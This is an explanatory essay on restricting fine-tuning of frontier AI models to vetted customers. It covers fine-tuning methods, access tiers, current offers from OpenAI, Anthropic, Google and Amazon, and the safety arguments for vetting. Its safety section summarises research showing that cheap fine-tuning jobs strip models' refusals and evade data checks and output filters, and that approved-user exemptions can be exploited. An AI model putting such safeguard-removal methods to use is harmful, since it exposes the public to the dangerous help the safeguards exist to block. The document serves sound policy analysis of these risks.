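# Gatekeeping objections to vetted-only customization of frontier AI models

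## What is customization of a model, and what is a trusted-customer tier?

Large language models are programs that produce text, computer code and other output in reply to written requests. The companies that build the most capable ones, known as frontier models, sell access over the internet. Customers can send requests and get answers, but this access does not by itself let them change the model. Some developers let only chosen customers train their strongest models further, and others offer no such training. Critics of this gatekeeping say that it favors large firms and governments, shuts out researchers, small companies and whole countries, and lets private firms decide without review who may shape strong models. The main defense is that further training can weaken a model's safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

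### Weights and fine-tuning

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that bring the output closer to what the developer wants. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an existing model further on a customer's data or goals, whereas sending a finished model a request, called a prompt, leaves them unchanged.

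Suppose a hospital group has an archive of radiology reports. Each report has a findings section, which describes the scan, and an impression, which answers the referring doctor's question in a few lines. The group wants a model that drafts impressions the way its own radiologists write them.

Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model on example inputs paired with the outputs the customer wants. Here the input is a findings section and the output is the impression that a radiologist wrote for it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for software developers, gives the minimum as ten pairs and recommends starting with fifty good ones. The customer uploads the file and picks a base model, and OpenAI's service then adjusts the weights until the model produces outputs like those in the file. OpenAI keeps the weights and gives the customer a name for the new version to use in later requests.

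In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader, which is code or a second model that scores each answer, so the method doesn't need fixed correct answers. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the service generates several answers to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, repeating this across the dataset. In the guide's example, which uses questions about a company's security policy, half the score comes from an exact match on a yes, no or "needs review" label and half from a second model's rating of the explanation. This method would suit the hospital group better for assigning diagnosis codes than for writing impressions, because experts can agree on the right code. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* lists medical coding among the applications.

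The method has a limit that matters for arguments about access. If the model never gets a task right, every answer scores zero and there is nothing to reinforce. Reinforcement fine-tuning amplifies what a model can already do some of the time, so a customer who may train only a weaker model can hit a wall that a stronger base model would not have. (OpenAI is winding down the platform that these guides describe, and has closed it to new users.)

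### What training adds to a prompt or a document search

The hospital group could get much of what it wants without training a model. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Sorin, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions*, tried this at the Mayo Clinic with 11,399 reports on scans of the lung arteries. For each of 599 test reports, their system found the most similar past cases and gave the model up to ten of them, including their impressions. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, word overlap with the radiologist's own text rose from about 0.35–0.37 without examples to 0.44–0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1. Closer wording does not necessarily mean better medical content, and a radiologist who reviewed the 50 lowest-scoring GPT-4o drafts identified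 invented findings in five. The experiment included no fine-tuned model. Sorin and colleagues think fine-tuning can go further by teaching the model an institution's own patterns, but that it requires data, computing and upkeep.

*Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) directly compares fine-tuning with document search. The researchers wrote multiple-choice questions about events that happened after their three test models' training data ended. Each question was meant to require several facts. One of the models, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, answered 28% correctly on its own, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Document search raised its score to 67%, and supervised fine-tuning raised it to 83%. Further training on the raw articles, without questions, raised it to only 33%. The supervised result probably overstates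 the benefit of fine-tuning, because the training questions had the same format as the test questions and came from the same articles, so some of the gain may come from practice with the format. The models are also small and old by current standards.

For plain facts, document search works better than training. In an experiment in *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights answered 82% of questions using facts learned in training, and 98.7% using document search instead. But storing facts in the weights allowed much shorter prompts, and it helped when a question required two facts and the search had to find both among 200,000 irrelevant sentences.

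So the case for training rests more on shaping behavior than on supplying facts. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says fine-tuning lets a customer use more examples than fit in one prompt, save money with shorter prompts, keep sensitive examples out of each request, and get a small, cheap model to do one job well. The last of these can be very valuable. In *MedSlice*, a project on dividing clinical notes into sections, small models fine-tuned on fewer than 500 notes outperformed proprietary models. A hospital that mostly needs its staff's questions answered from a policy manual would gain much less from fine-tuning. How much a customer loses when it is refused fine-tuning depends on which of these things it is trying to do.

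### Levels of access

The idea that a developer can control changes to a model separately from its use goes back at least to *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022). The chapter distinguished use controls, which govern who may use a system and for what, from modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. It also described an intermediate option, in which a developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets customers modify it "at arm's length" after vetting each proposed change.

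Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, sorted access into five categories: sampling (sending prompts and reading the output), fine-tuning, inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals directly, and access to background material such as training data. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, added the question of who gets what, describing any access decision by the part of the model on offer, the style of access, and the group that receives it.

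Those works are mostly about researchers and public policy. Most arrangements for paying customers fall into four levels. An API, or application programming interface, connects a customer's software to the model.

| Level | What the hospital group can do | Who runs the training | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Send findings, add past reports as examples, receive drafts | No one | The developer |
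| Fine-tuning by API | Upload example pairs or a grader, then use the new version | The developer's automated service | The developer |
| Bespoke training | Agree on data, methods and goals with the developer's staff | The developer's staff | Normally the developer |
| Possession of the weights | Download, run, inspect, retrain and copy the model | The hospital group or anyone it hires | The hospital group |

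Options vary within each level. A fine-tuning API may offer only supervised fine-tuning; Bucknall and Trager list reinforcement learning and training with a customer-written loss function as separate options. Bespoke training can customize a model more deeply than any standard API, but it is arranged by private contract, so its price and conditions need not be public.

The developer loses the most control at the last level, where others can download the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model: monitor use, limit its rate, update safeguards, investigate abuse, cut off a customer or retire the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of this to that copy. A model offered only at the first three levels is a closed model. An open-weight model is one whose weights others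 can download, run and fine-tune, subject to its license.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts outside evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, which don't correspond one-to-one with the four above. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls for shared terms for access tiers.

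### What makes a tier a trusted-customer tier

A trusted-customer tier is a level of access open only to customers whom the developer, a cloud company or a government has approved. Its opposite is self-serve access, which is open to any customer who accepts the terms and pays. Companies use many names for restricted programs, and the names are not very informative, so it is more useful to ask four questions about each program.

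Toh and Jain propose sorting whole AI systems into three tiers that cover the right to use them as well as to download them. They say developers could set the tiers under their own published rules, regulators could set them through legal thresholds, or an independent body could certify systems against published tests. They recommend the independent body, arguing that developers' decisions lack outside verification and that legal thresholds are slow and coarse.

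Vetting can cover an applicant's identity, location, ownership, purpose or security, as well as the modification itself. For example, OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning service automatically screened every training file, so even a self-serve product can have a form of gatekeeping that checks the data rather than the customer.

Approval might let a customer prompt a stronger model, use a model with looser filters, fine-tune a model, or do several of these. Approval for one doesn't necessarily include the others.

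**Can a refused applicant challenge the decision?** A right to challenge a refusal requires at least a stated reason and a review by someone other than the original decision-maker. Without published criteria, an applicant has little basis for arguing that the refusal was wrong.

One existing customization tier is reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which is by invitation only, according to Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a guide for its cloud customers. The guide directs anyone interested to their Microsoft account team, but it gives no criteria for an invitation and no way to contest a refusal.

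### Use access and customization access

Use access is permission to send a model prompts and receive its answers, without changing it. Customization access is permission to change the model by training it. A customer can have privileged use access and no customization access. For example, Sheba, a large Israeli hospital, will get early access to OpenAI's newest models for research, but OpenAI will not train its models on the hospital's data, according to PYMNTS's *Hospitals Follow Banks’ Playbook for Taming Generic AI*. The models available for use and for customization can also differ. In a guide that recommended GPT-5.6 for new prompting work, OpenAI listed the much older GPT-4.1 as the newest model open to supervised fine-tuning.

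Much of the public evidence from 2026 on restricted tiers concerns use, and there are good reasons not to treat it as evidence about customization. One reason is that the risks may differ, because a safety test on prompts examines one set of weights and fine-tuning produces another. Kembery and colleagues warn that future models might resist attacks through some styles of access much better than through others, and they want evaluators to test each style separately. Evidence that the public can safely prompt a model therefore doesn't show that the public can safely train it. The reverse inference also fails, since a fine-tuning service that screens every training file may be easier to police than a chat window with millions of users.

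Being unable to customize a model also has different consequences from being unable to use it. A hospital group that cannot use a model at all loses all of the model's benefits. If it can use the model but not train it, it still has prompts and document search, and loses only the added benefit of fine-tuning. Some researchers, however, cannot do their work without fine-tuning. One academic told Bucknall and Trager that a project on how models behave after fine-tuning could not go ahead without a practical way to fine-tune.

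A list of the companies with early access to a model does not show who may train it. The list may show that a developer favors certain customers, which is a reason to look for the same pattern in customization, but that pattern would still have to be found there.

### The three objections

The unequal-access objection is that vetting gives large firms, governments and favored countries a better version of the technology than their rivals can get. In an example from Kembery and colleagues, limits on fine-tuning may fall hardest on speakers of languages that models handle badly, because fine-tuning is one way to improve how models handle those languages.

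The exclusion objection is that vetting stops researchers and small firms from doing work they could do safely, because they lack the money, staff or connections to pass it. Before the present tiers existed, *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) raised the question of how access programs for researchers could avoid entrenching inequalities among them.

The discretion objection is that a private company decides who may shape a powerful technology without having to answer to anyone for the decision. In 2022, Shevlane called a version of this an "obvious criticism" of structured access and noted that a commercial interest in selling AI services makes it worse. Shevlane replied that giving everyone the technology does not solve the problem, because each user can then do as they like with a model but has no say over what others do with it. On that view, the way to share the developer's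 power is to put access decisions under public rules or an outside body, which is a different demand from releasing the weights.

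## Who can fine-tune the strongest closed models today?

As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers pay to prompt their strongest models (GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models), but don't publicly offer fine-tuning for any of them. The closed models that customers can fine-tune are older or smaller, and the terms vary a lot between companies.

The evidence is firmest for OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for the model it released in September, lists fine-tuning as "Not supported", and there is no sign that OpenAI treats the later GPT-6.2 Astra differently. Google put four Gemini 4 models on general sale between October 13 and November 18, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for those months announce tuning only for Gemini 3-generation models. Anthropic has contract terms for fine-tuning but doesn't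 advertise it for any current model. This evidence covers only public offers, and any of the three companies could have a private agreement with a large customer.

The table lists the main offers for closed models. Its last column goes by release dates, which are only a rough guide to ability.

| Route | Newest model open to training | Method | Who is eligible | Price | Distance from the developer's best |
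|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own platform | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | Supervised | Existing customers with recent use of a tuned model, until January 6, 2027 | Metered | 17 months older than GPT-6 Astra |
| Microsoft, self-serve | o4-mini (April 2025) | Reinforcement | Any customer | Metered; jobs pause at $5,000 | 17 months older than GPT-6 Astra |
| Microsoft, gated | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Reinforcement | Invited customers | Metered; jobs pause at $5,000 | 13 months older than GPT-6 Astra |
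| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024); current status unclear | Supervised | Amazon cloud customers | Metered | 32 months older than Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | Supervised | Any customer | Metered; tuned models cost 1.5 times the base price to use | 11 weeks older than Gemini 4 Neon, and in a lighter class |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Reinforcement (preview) | Any customer | As above | Behind both Gemini 3.8 and Gemini 4 |
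| Amazon, standard | Nova 2 Lite (December 2025) | Supervised, reinforcement | Any customer | Metered | A year older than Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Nova models, some before wide release | Every stage from pre-training on | Approved subscribers | $100,000 a year at launch, according to press reports | Ahead of the Nova models on general sale |

### How OpenAI opened and closed self-serve training

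In August 2023 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran the free version of ChatGPT, to developers. Privacy was an early worry because OpenAI kept customers' data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. In ITPro's *Fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo opens door for company-specific models, GPT-4 level performance*, Ruth McGuinness of the technology firm Kainos welcomed the service but advised against including sensitive content. The job site Indeed shows why companies wanted the service. It trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. According to OpenAI, each prompt to the trained model needed 80% fewer tokens, the fragments of text by which OpenAI bills developers. The site went from under one million messages a month to roughly 20 million.

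OpenAI then offered fine-tuning for models closer to its best. In August 2024 it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o, its flagship at the time, to all paying developers. In May 2025 it added reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini, a small reasoning model released three weeks earlier. VentureBeat's *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini* reports that customers paid only for training steps that were completed and kept. So in 2024 and 2025 a small company could train OpenAI models close to the newest on sale without asking permission.

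OpenAI also ran a Custom Models program, in which it invited selected organizations to work with a dedicated group of its researchers on their own version of GPT-4. They could change every step of the training process, from extra pre-training on texts in their field to a custom round of reinforcement learning, and each had exclusive use of the resulting model. OpenAI aimed the program at organizations with private datasets of "billions of tokens at minimum". A billion tokens is about 750 million English words, so a hospital group would need some 2.5 million radiology reports averaging 300 words to reach the first billion. This threshold excludes most organizations, regardless of their security or purposes.

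On May 7, 2026 OpenAI told customers that it was closing the self-serve platform. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a running list of products that the company is withdrawing, gives three dates:

- From May 7, 2026, organizations that had never run a fine-tuning job could not start one.
- From July 2, 2026, organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could not create new jobs.
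- From January 6, 2027, the remaining active customers cannot create new jobs either.

Models that customers have already trained keep working until OpenAI retires the base model. The closure involves no vetting. For the eight months from May to January, access to training depends on a customer's history with the product. A hobbyist who regularly uses a tuned model can keep training until January, while a hospital with excellent security that never tried fine-tuning lost the option in May. This arrangement is hard to describe as either self-serve or a trusted-customer tier.

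The retirement of base models matters as much as the three dates. OpenAI scheduled tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for removal on October 23, 2026. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on the company's developer forum, one user said only GPT-4.1 variants were by then open to supervised fine-tuning and only o4-mini to reinforcement fine-tuning. If that is right, OpenAI's platform has offered no reinforcement fine-tuning since late October, more than two months before its official end. OpenAI's suggested replacements are newer models such as GPT-5.6 Terra, which customers can prompt but not train. A company that moves to one has to use instructions and examples to recreate what it had trained the old model to do. The same forum user asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted. OpenAI had set no shutdown date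 for the full-size GPT-4.1 as of late July.

### GPT-5 by invitation at Microsoft

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, and has its own rules for training them. It lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as "generally available", with an asterisk, although access is by invitation only. In the cloud business, "generally available" means that a product is finished and supported rather than in trial, but access can still be restricted. Google uses the same label for Gemini 4 Neon for cyber, a version of its model that only organizations approved under its Fairwind Program may prompt. Anyone relying on these labels would wrongly count both offers as open.

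The main obstacle to fine-tuning GPT-5 is getting an invitation, not the price. Microsoft automatically pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000, which a medium-sized company could afford. The customer can then use the latest version of the model or resume training without further cost limits.

Invitation-only fine-tuning of GPT-5 is the clearest case of favored customization access to an OpenAI model, but the advantage is smaller than the word "gated" suggests. Other customers can train o4-mini under the same pricing rule, so invited customers gain a base model that is four months newer and considerably more capable, but not close to the frontier. OpenAI will remove this version of GPT-5 from its own API on December 11, 2026, and Microsoft already sells prompting access to GPT-6 Astra, which is 13 months newer. For some jobs, the newer model with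 a good prompt may do better than a fine-tuned GPT-5.

### Anthropic's terms without a model

Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which supplement its standard contracts, the company "may offer" fine-tuning or other customization services. The customer's training data counts as the customer's content. Anthropic's contracts otherwise prohibit training, but the terms allow it solely for the customer's use of the fine-tuning service. The terms don't specify a model, price or conditions of entry.

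A separate clause covers trusted access and verification programs, in which customers can apply for models, features or configurations that others don't get. The wording is broad enough to include permission to train a model. In the best-documented example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, verified organizations can prompt certain Claude models for defensive security work with some of the usual restrictions lifted, but they do not train the models. The program is also available through Google's cloud. Anthropic can suspend or end a customer's access to such a program with whatever notice, if any, the program's terms specify.

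Anthropic's known public offer of customization dates from 2024, when Amazon opened supervised fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock, its service for running models from many companies. Haiku was the smallest of the three Claude 3 models, and Amazon probably no longer accepts new training jobs for it. No later Claude model appears to have been offered for public fine-tuning. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic never opened training of its flagship to all paying customers, so it had no comparable offer to withdraw.

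### Google's Flash models

Google currently has the most open offer of the three leading developers. It made supervised fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on October 19, 2026, and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on November 20. Customers had to wait 11 weeks after the general release of 3.8 Flash before they could train it. By then it had a successor, because Google had launched Gemini 4 Hydrogen, the fast model to which it now directs 3.8 Flash users, eight days earlier.

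Every Gemini 3 model that Google has opened to tuning belongs to the Flash or Flash-Lite line, which trades some ability for speed and low cost, so a comparison of dates alone makes Google look closer to the frontier than it is. In 2025 Google had also let customers tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, from its stronger line. *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a forum post from spring 2026, describes a customer running a commercial service on tuned versions of 2.5 Pro. Those versions were scheduled to shut down on June 17, and the customer had no Gemini 3 model to replace them with. The autumn releases gave such customers a replacement, but only from a lighter class of model.

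Until October, Google also restricted tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, offering it as a preview to customers on an approved list. In *Allowlist request*, a forum post from June, Dev_Team1 asked to join, with a dataset ready and billing active. The team was building a live interview tool and had done all it could with prompts. A reply directed the team to its sales representative, if it had one, or to another forum. General access came about four months later. In another post, *Request*, the founder of TypeScience, a startup in Google's program for young companies, asked for access to Gemini 3.1 tuning after training Gemini 2.5 Flash. The posts show that a small customer could struggle to find out whom to ask. Because they come from people who had trouble getting in, they can't show whom Google admitted or on what grounds.

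Google offers supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement fine-tuning, and preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Google Cloud recommends at least 100 examples for supervised fine-tuning and from a few dozen to a few hundred prompts for reinforcement fine-tuning. The reinforcement method covers only Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*. This method trains an adapter, a small set of additional weights used with the original model. Training an adapter is much cheaper than retraining the whole model, but full retraining can reach higher quality on very complex tasks.

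For Gemini 3 and later models, Google Cloud charges 1.5 times the base model's rate to use a tuned version. A customer who tunes a model in order to use shorter prompts must therefore cut them by a third to break even on prompt costs. Cutting them by 80%, as Indeed did, would make them cost 70% less. A customer whose prompts were already short would pay more than before and would need better answers to justify the expense.

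### Nova Forge

Amazon sells customization of its closed Nova models at two levels. The ordinary level is self-serve. In December 2025, Amazon added reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock and promised, in *AWS Simplifies Model Customization* (2025), to put advanced customization "into the hands of any developer".

The higher level, Nova Forge, lets a customer intervene much earlier in a model's training. Subscribers get checkpoints, which are copies of a Nova model saved at different stages, and continue the training from there with their own data mixed into Amazon's. According to AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, a model absorbs a new field best at the early checkpoints, and mixing the data keeps it from losing general skills. Later stages include reinforcement learning with graders that run on the customer's own systems. A manufacturer could, for example,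 score answers with its own physics simulator, which would be far too large to upload as a grading script. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, subscribers also get privileged access to new Nova models before they are widely available, so they can customize models that the public can't yet prompt.

Press reports at the launch in December 2025 put the price of a Nova Forge subscription at $100,000 a year. AWS shows the current price on the application page in its online console. According to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*, applicants must also wait for the Nova team to approve their request and confirm it by email. The setup instructions don't list the criteria for approval. Customers also have to set up a cluster of training machines on Amazon's cloud, which adds to the cost.

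Amazon requires a further approval to loosen safeguards. AWS can adjust the content moderation of Nova Lite 1.0 and Nova Pro 1.0 for a customer whose work requires it, but the customer must first ask an Amazon account manager whether its business model is suitable. Permission to train a model deeply therefore doesn't include permission to relax its filters. If the filters still work after training, which the approval process can't establish, this separation weakens any argument that a developer must refuse deep customization to keep control of its safeguards.

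AWS's named customers for Nova Forge include Sony, Reddit and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, as well as much smaller companies such as Cosine AI and Nimbus Therapeutics. But most university groups and young startups can't afford the subscription, which costs $100,000 a year. GlobalFoundries told AWS that its customized Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one measure of writing code for the chipmaker's own systems. AWS chose this testimonial to sell the product, and Sonnet 4.5 dates from 2025, but the result is plausible because no outside model had seen the company's private code. It suggests that training a modest model can work better than prompting a strong one when the task is narrow and the data are private.

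Amazon has since released Ergo, an open-weight model that nobody needs approval to train. Amazon (2026) published it on December 1. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that the weights are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

### How much an older base model costs the customer

How much a gap of 13 or 17 months matters depends heavily on the task. The test results Amazon published with Ergo give some idea of the effect, because they include GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.5, which is itself newer than any OpenAI model that customers can train.

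| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 83.3 | 87.5 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 69.2 | 71.2 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's internal test of very long tasks) | 7.3 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work on a computer) | 6.3 | 67.9 |

On the first two tests, a customer limited to a model one generation old would lose little, and well-chosen training might make up the difference. On the last two, the older model fails almost everything, and reinforcement fine-tuning can't do much with so few successes to build on. The hospital group that wants a model to use its radiologists' phrasing can probably manage with an older one, but a laboratory that wants to train an assistant for long experiments probably can't. For that laboratory, the age of the available models matters more than the price or the application form.

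These comparisons use models that haven't been fine-tuned, and Amazon ran many of the tests itself. A direct comparison would test a fine-tuned older model against a prompted newer one on the same task, and the result would vary by task.

### Open to all, to some, or to nobody

As far as the public record shows, the three leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't let any outside customer train their best models. A bank has no advantage over a startup unless it has a private deal. Critics of gatekeeping often talk as though favored customers were training these models while everyone else was shut out, but the inequality is between the developers, who can train the models for their own products, and all their customers, who can't.

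The complaint about favored customers applies to GPT-5 at Microsoft and Nova Forge, where some applicants are accepted and others may not be. Published criteria would make the most difference there. Any paying customer can start tuning Gemini 3.8 Flash or standard Nova, so the remaining grievance is that the stronger models aren't available for tuning. A right of appeal wouldn't help customers with that grievance, or those who want to train Claude Fable 5.2, because they have no individual refusal to appeal.

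Access can also change quickly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite went from an approved list to general sale within months. OpenAI restricted its platform from all customers to existing ones, and will close it to everyone in January. A criticism of either company that was accurate in June 2026 could be wrong by December.

Restricted programs for the newest models cover use rather than training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went first to a limited set of organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access program, with other paying customers and developers due to follow within days. Those organizations could prompt the model early but had no announced right to train it. Google's cyber models are closer to vetted-only customization. Google gave Gemini 3.8 Flash extra training for security work, then let approved customers prompt the result.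 Those customers have a specially trained model that others can't get, but Google decided what to train it for.

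## What is the safety case for admitting only vetted customers?

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes without the customer intending it. Checks on training data miss some of the jobs that do this, and the changed model may then serve many people who had no part in training it. Supporters of vetting conclude that the developer needs to know who is training its model and be able to stop them. The evidence about the risks of fine-tuning is strong, but it is less clear that choosing customers is the best response, because a developer can also inspect the training job and the resulting model.

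### How fine-tuning weakens safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, and further training can wear it away. In experiments described in Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), very small training jobs made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 answer most harmful requests, including kinds that the training data didn't cover. The job cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The researchers inferred that the training had exposed what the models could already do rather than taught them anything harmful. If that is right, the danger depends on how capable the base model is, which is a reason to be stricter with the strongest models than with GPT-4.1.

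The researchers also trained the models on popular, harmless datasets, which weakened the safeguards too, though by less. A hospital group could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by training it on its radiology reports. Vetting doesn't prevent this, because the hospital's good intentions and excellent security wouldn't change the effect of the training, so someone has to test the finished model.

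Those models are old, and developers have since added protections outside the model. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers, which are separate models that check requests and answers and block help with weapons of mass destruction. Training the main model leaves the classifiers unchanged, and they are hard to get past by prompting. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got past them on the first question about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight questions, after an average of 50 hours.

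Filters of this kind reduce the problem but don't solve it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment on GPT-4 in which harmful training through OpenAI's service got past four layers of defense: checks on the data, added safety examples, tests of the finished model, and filters on its output. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still listed the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an open problem.

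Some developers' safety policies treat fine-tuning access as a risk. Anthropic names fine-tuning as a form of access that "may make safeguards more difficult to enforce", and a designated officer must review the company's protections before it offers such access. Nvidia promises to restrict "at-will fine tuning" of frontier models without safeguards in NeMo, its customization tool, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The same review scored Nvidia 0% for proof that its containment measures, which include access controls, would be enough.

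### What the developer gains by knowing the customer

A fault that enters a model in training can affect many people. Indeed's model was used for millions of messages a month to job seekers who had no say in its training. But the worst cases may involve a single user. Anthropic's analysis of weapons risks assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that the company can often fix a newly found way around its filters within ten days. Someone who had trained away a strong model's refusals, and could also get past the filters, might get help for that long before the developer noticed.

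A developer that hosts the model can detect such misuse and cut the customer off, as Toh and Jain point out. But it can do the same with self-serve customers, since it can close any account. Identity checks make a ban last. Without them, a banned customer needs only an email address and a payment card to return the next day under another name. This is a good reason to verify every applicant's identity, which is very different from admitting a chosen few.

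Vetting also makes approved access a target for attackers. One route to a weapon that Anthropic considers is abuse of its exemption for trusted users, who may prompt models without the usual filters. An attacker could win approval or steal an approved customer's credentials. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because it manually checks each organization's legitimacy, compliance with its policies and information security, and then monitors use. The exemption covers only the use of models, but a customization tier would have the same weakness, and a thief who got into an approved customer's account would also get the customer's trained models.

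European regulators accept vetting as a legitimate safety measure. The EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists "limiting API access to vetted users" as an example of a safety mitigation, alongside filtering model inputs and outputs. The wording refers to API access in general, so it covers use at least as much as customization. The code doesn't require vetting, but it does call for mitigations that withstand fine-tuning attacks.

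### When the alternative is no access at all

The case for a vetted tier is much stronger if the alternative is that nobody outside the company can train the model, which is a realistic prospect. In October OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1, along with its tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains GPT-4.1 just before training closes on January 6 will get little more than a week's use from the tuned model, unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running on dedicated capacity.

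Microsoft's invitation-only fine-tuning of GPT-5 gives some customers something that nobody would otherwise have, without taking access away from the rest. The developer can also watch what its first customers do, fix what goes wrong and then admit more. The EU code mentions expanding access gradually in this way. Google eventually opened its restricted tuning of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to everyone, although it hasn't said that safety was the reason for the restriction.

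A developer can therefore fairly say that its vetted tier widens access if it would otherwise offer nothing for safety reasons. OpenAI's fine-tuning closure doesn't seem to have been about safety. Tessl, a software company, covered OpenAI's explanatory email to developers under the heading "Frontier models reduce the need for fine-tuning". If OpenAI thinks its customers no longer need the product, better vetting won't persuade it to restore it.

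Not every developer has thought its flagship model too dangerous for self-serve training. A November 2025 comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, treated Gemini 2.5 Pro as Google's leading model and recorded that Google offered supervised fine-tuning of it, with safety mitigations. So a year ago Google judged that it could let customers train its flagship without choosing which ones. Models have become far more capable since, and that judgment may not hold for Gemini 4, but a developer that now says self-serve training is impossible should explain what has changed.

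The comparison with no access also leaves out the possible harm to excluded competitors. If 50 companies can train the model, they and their customers benefit, but a startup that competes with one of them may be worse off than if neither company could train it.

### Protecting the technology is a separate reason

A developer may also want to keep its technology from competitors, which sometimes protects the public too. A thief who had a model's weights could run it without filters, and both Anthropic and the EU code treat theft as a safety risk. But a customer who fine-tunes through an API never receives the weights, so the risk of theft is a much better reason for caution about bespoke projects that give outsiders deeper access than about API fine-tuning.

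A competitor could also try to train its own model on a frontier model's answers. OpenAI's own guide explains how to collect a large model's best outputs and train a smaller model on them. But the competitor would only need to be able to use the frontier model, so refusing it fine-tuning does little to prevent this.

One way to tell safety reasons from commercial ones is to imagine an applicant that is honest, secure and a direct competitor. A rule meant to protect the public would admit it. A developer may have good commercial grounds for refusing it, but those grounds should be judged as commercial ones, and the danger of biological weapons does not strengthen them.

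### An invented example

A made-up example shows the trade-off in vetting. Suppose 10,000 customers apply to train a model, and 10 of them mean harm. The developer runs a check that stops 9 of the 10 but also wrongly refuses 5% of the 9,990 honest applicants, or about 500. The check therefore refuses about 55 honest applicants for each harmful one it stops.

Alternatively, the developer could invite 50 customers it knows to be honest and refuse everyone else. This would also stop the tenth harmful applicant, but it would refuse 9,940 honest ones, about 9,440 more than the check does.

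The best policy depends on how H, the average harm a harmful applicant would do if admitted, compares with C, the average loss from refusing an honest one. The check beats admitting everyone if 9H is greater than 500C, which means H is more than about 55 times C. The invitation list beats the check only if H is more than about 9,440 times C.

| Cost of refusing one honest applicant | The check beats open admission if one harmful applicant would do more than | The invitation list beats the check if one harmful applicant would do more than |
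|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | about $55,500 of harm | about $9.4 million of harm |
| $10,000 | about $555,000 | about $94 million |
| $100,000 | about $5.6 million | about $940 million |

A hospital group that can get most of what it wants from prompts might belong in the top row, and a laboratory whose project depends on training a strong model might belong in the bottom row. If the typical harmful applicant would run a scam that costs its victims $200,000, the developer should admit everyone unless refusals do very little harm. If each harmful applicant instead had a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the average harm would be $1 billion, and admitting only vetted customers would be the better policy in every row.

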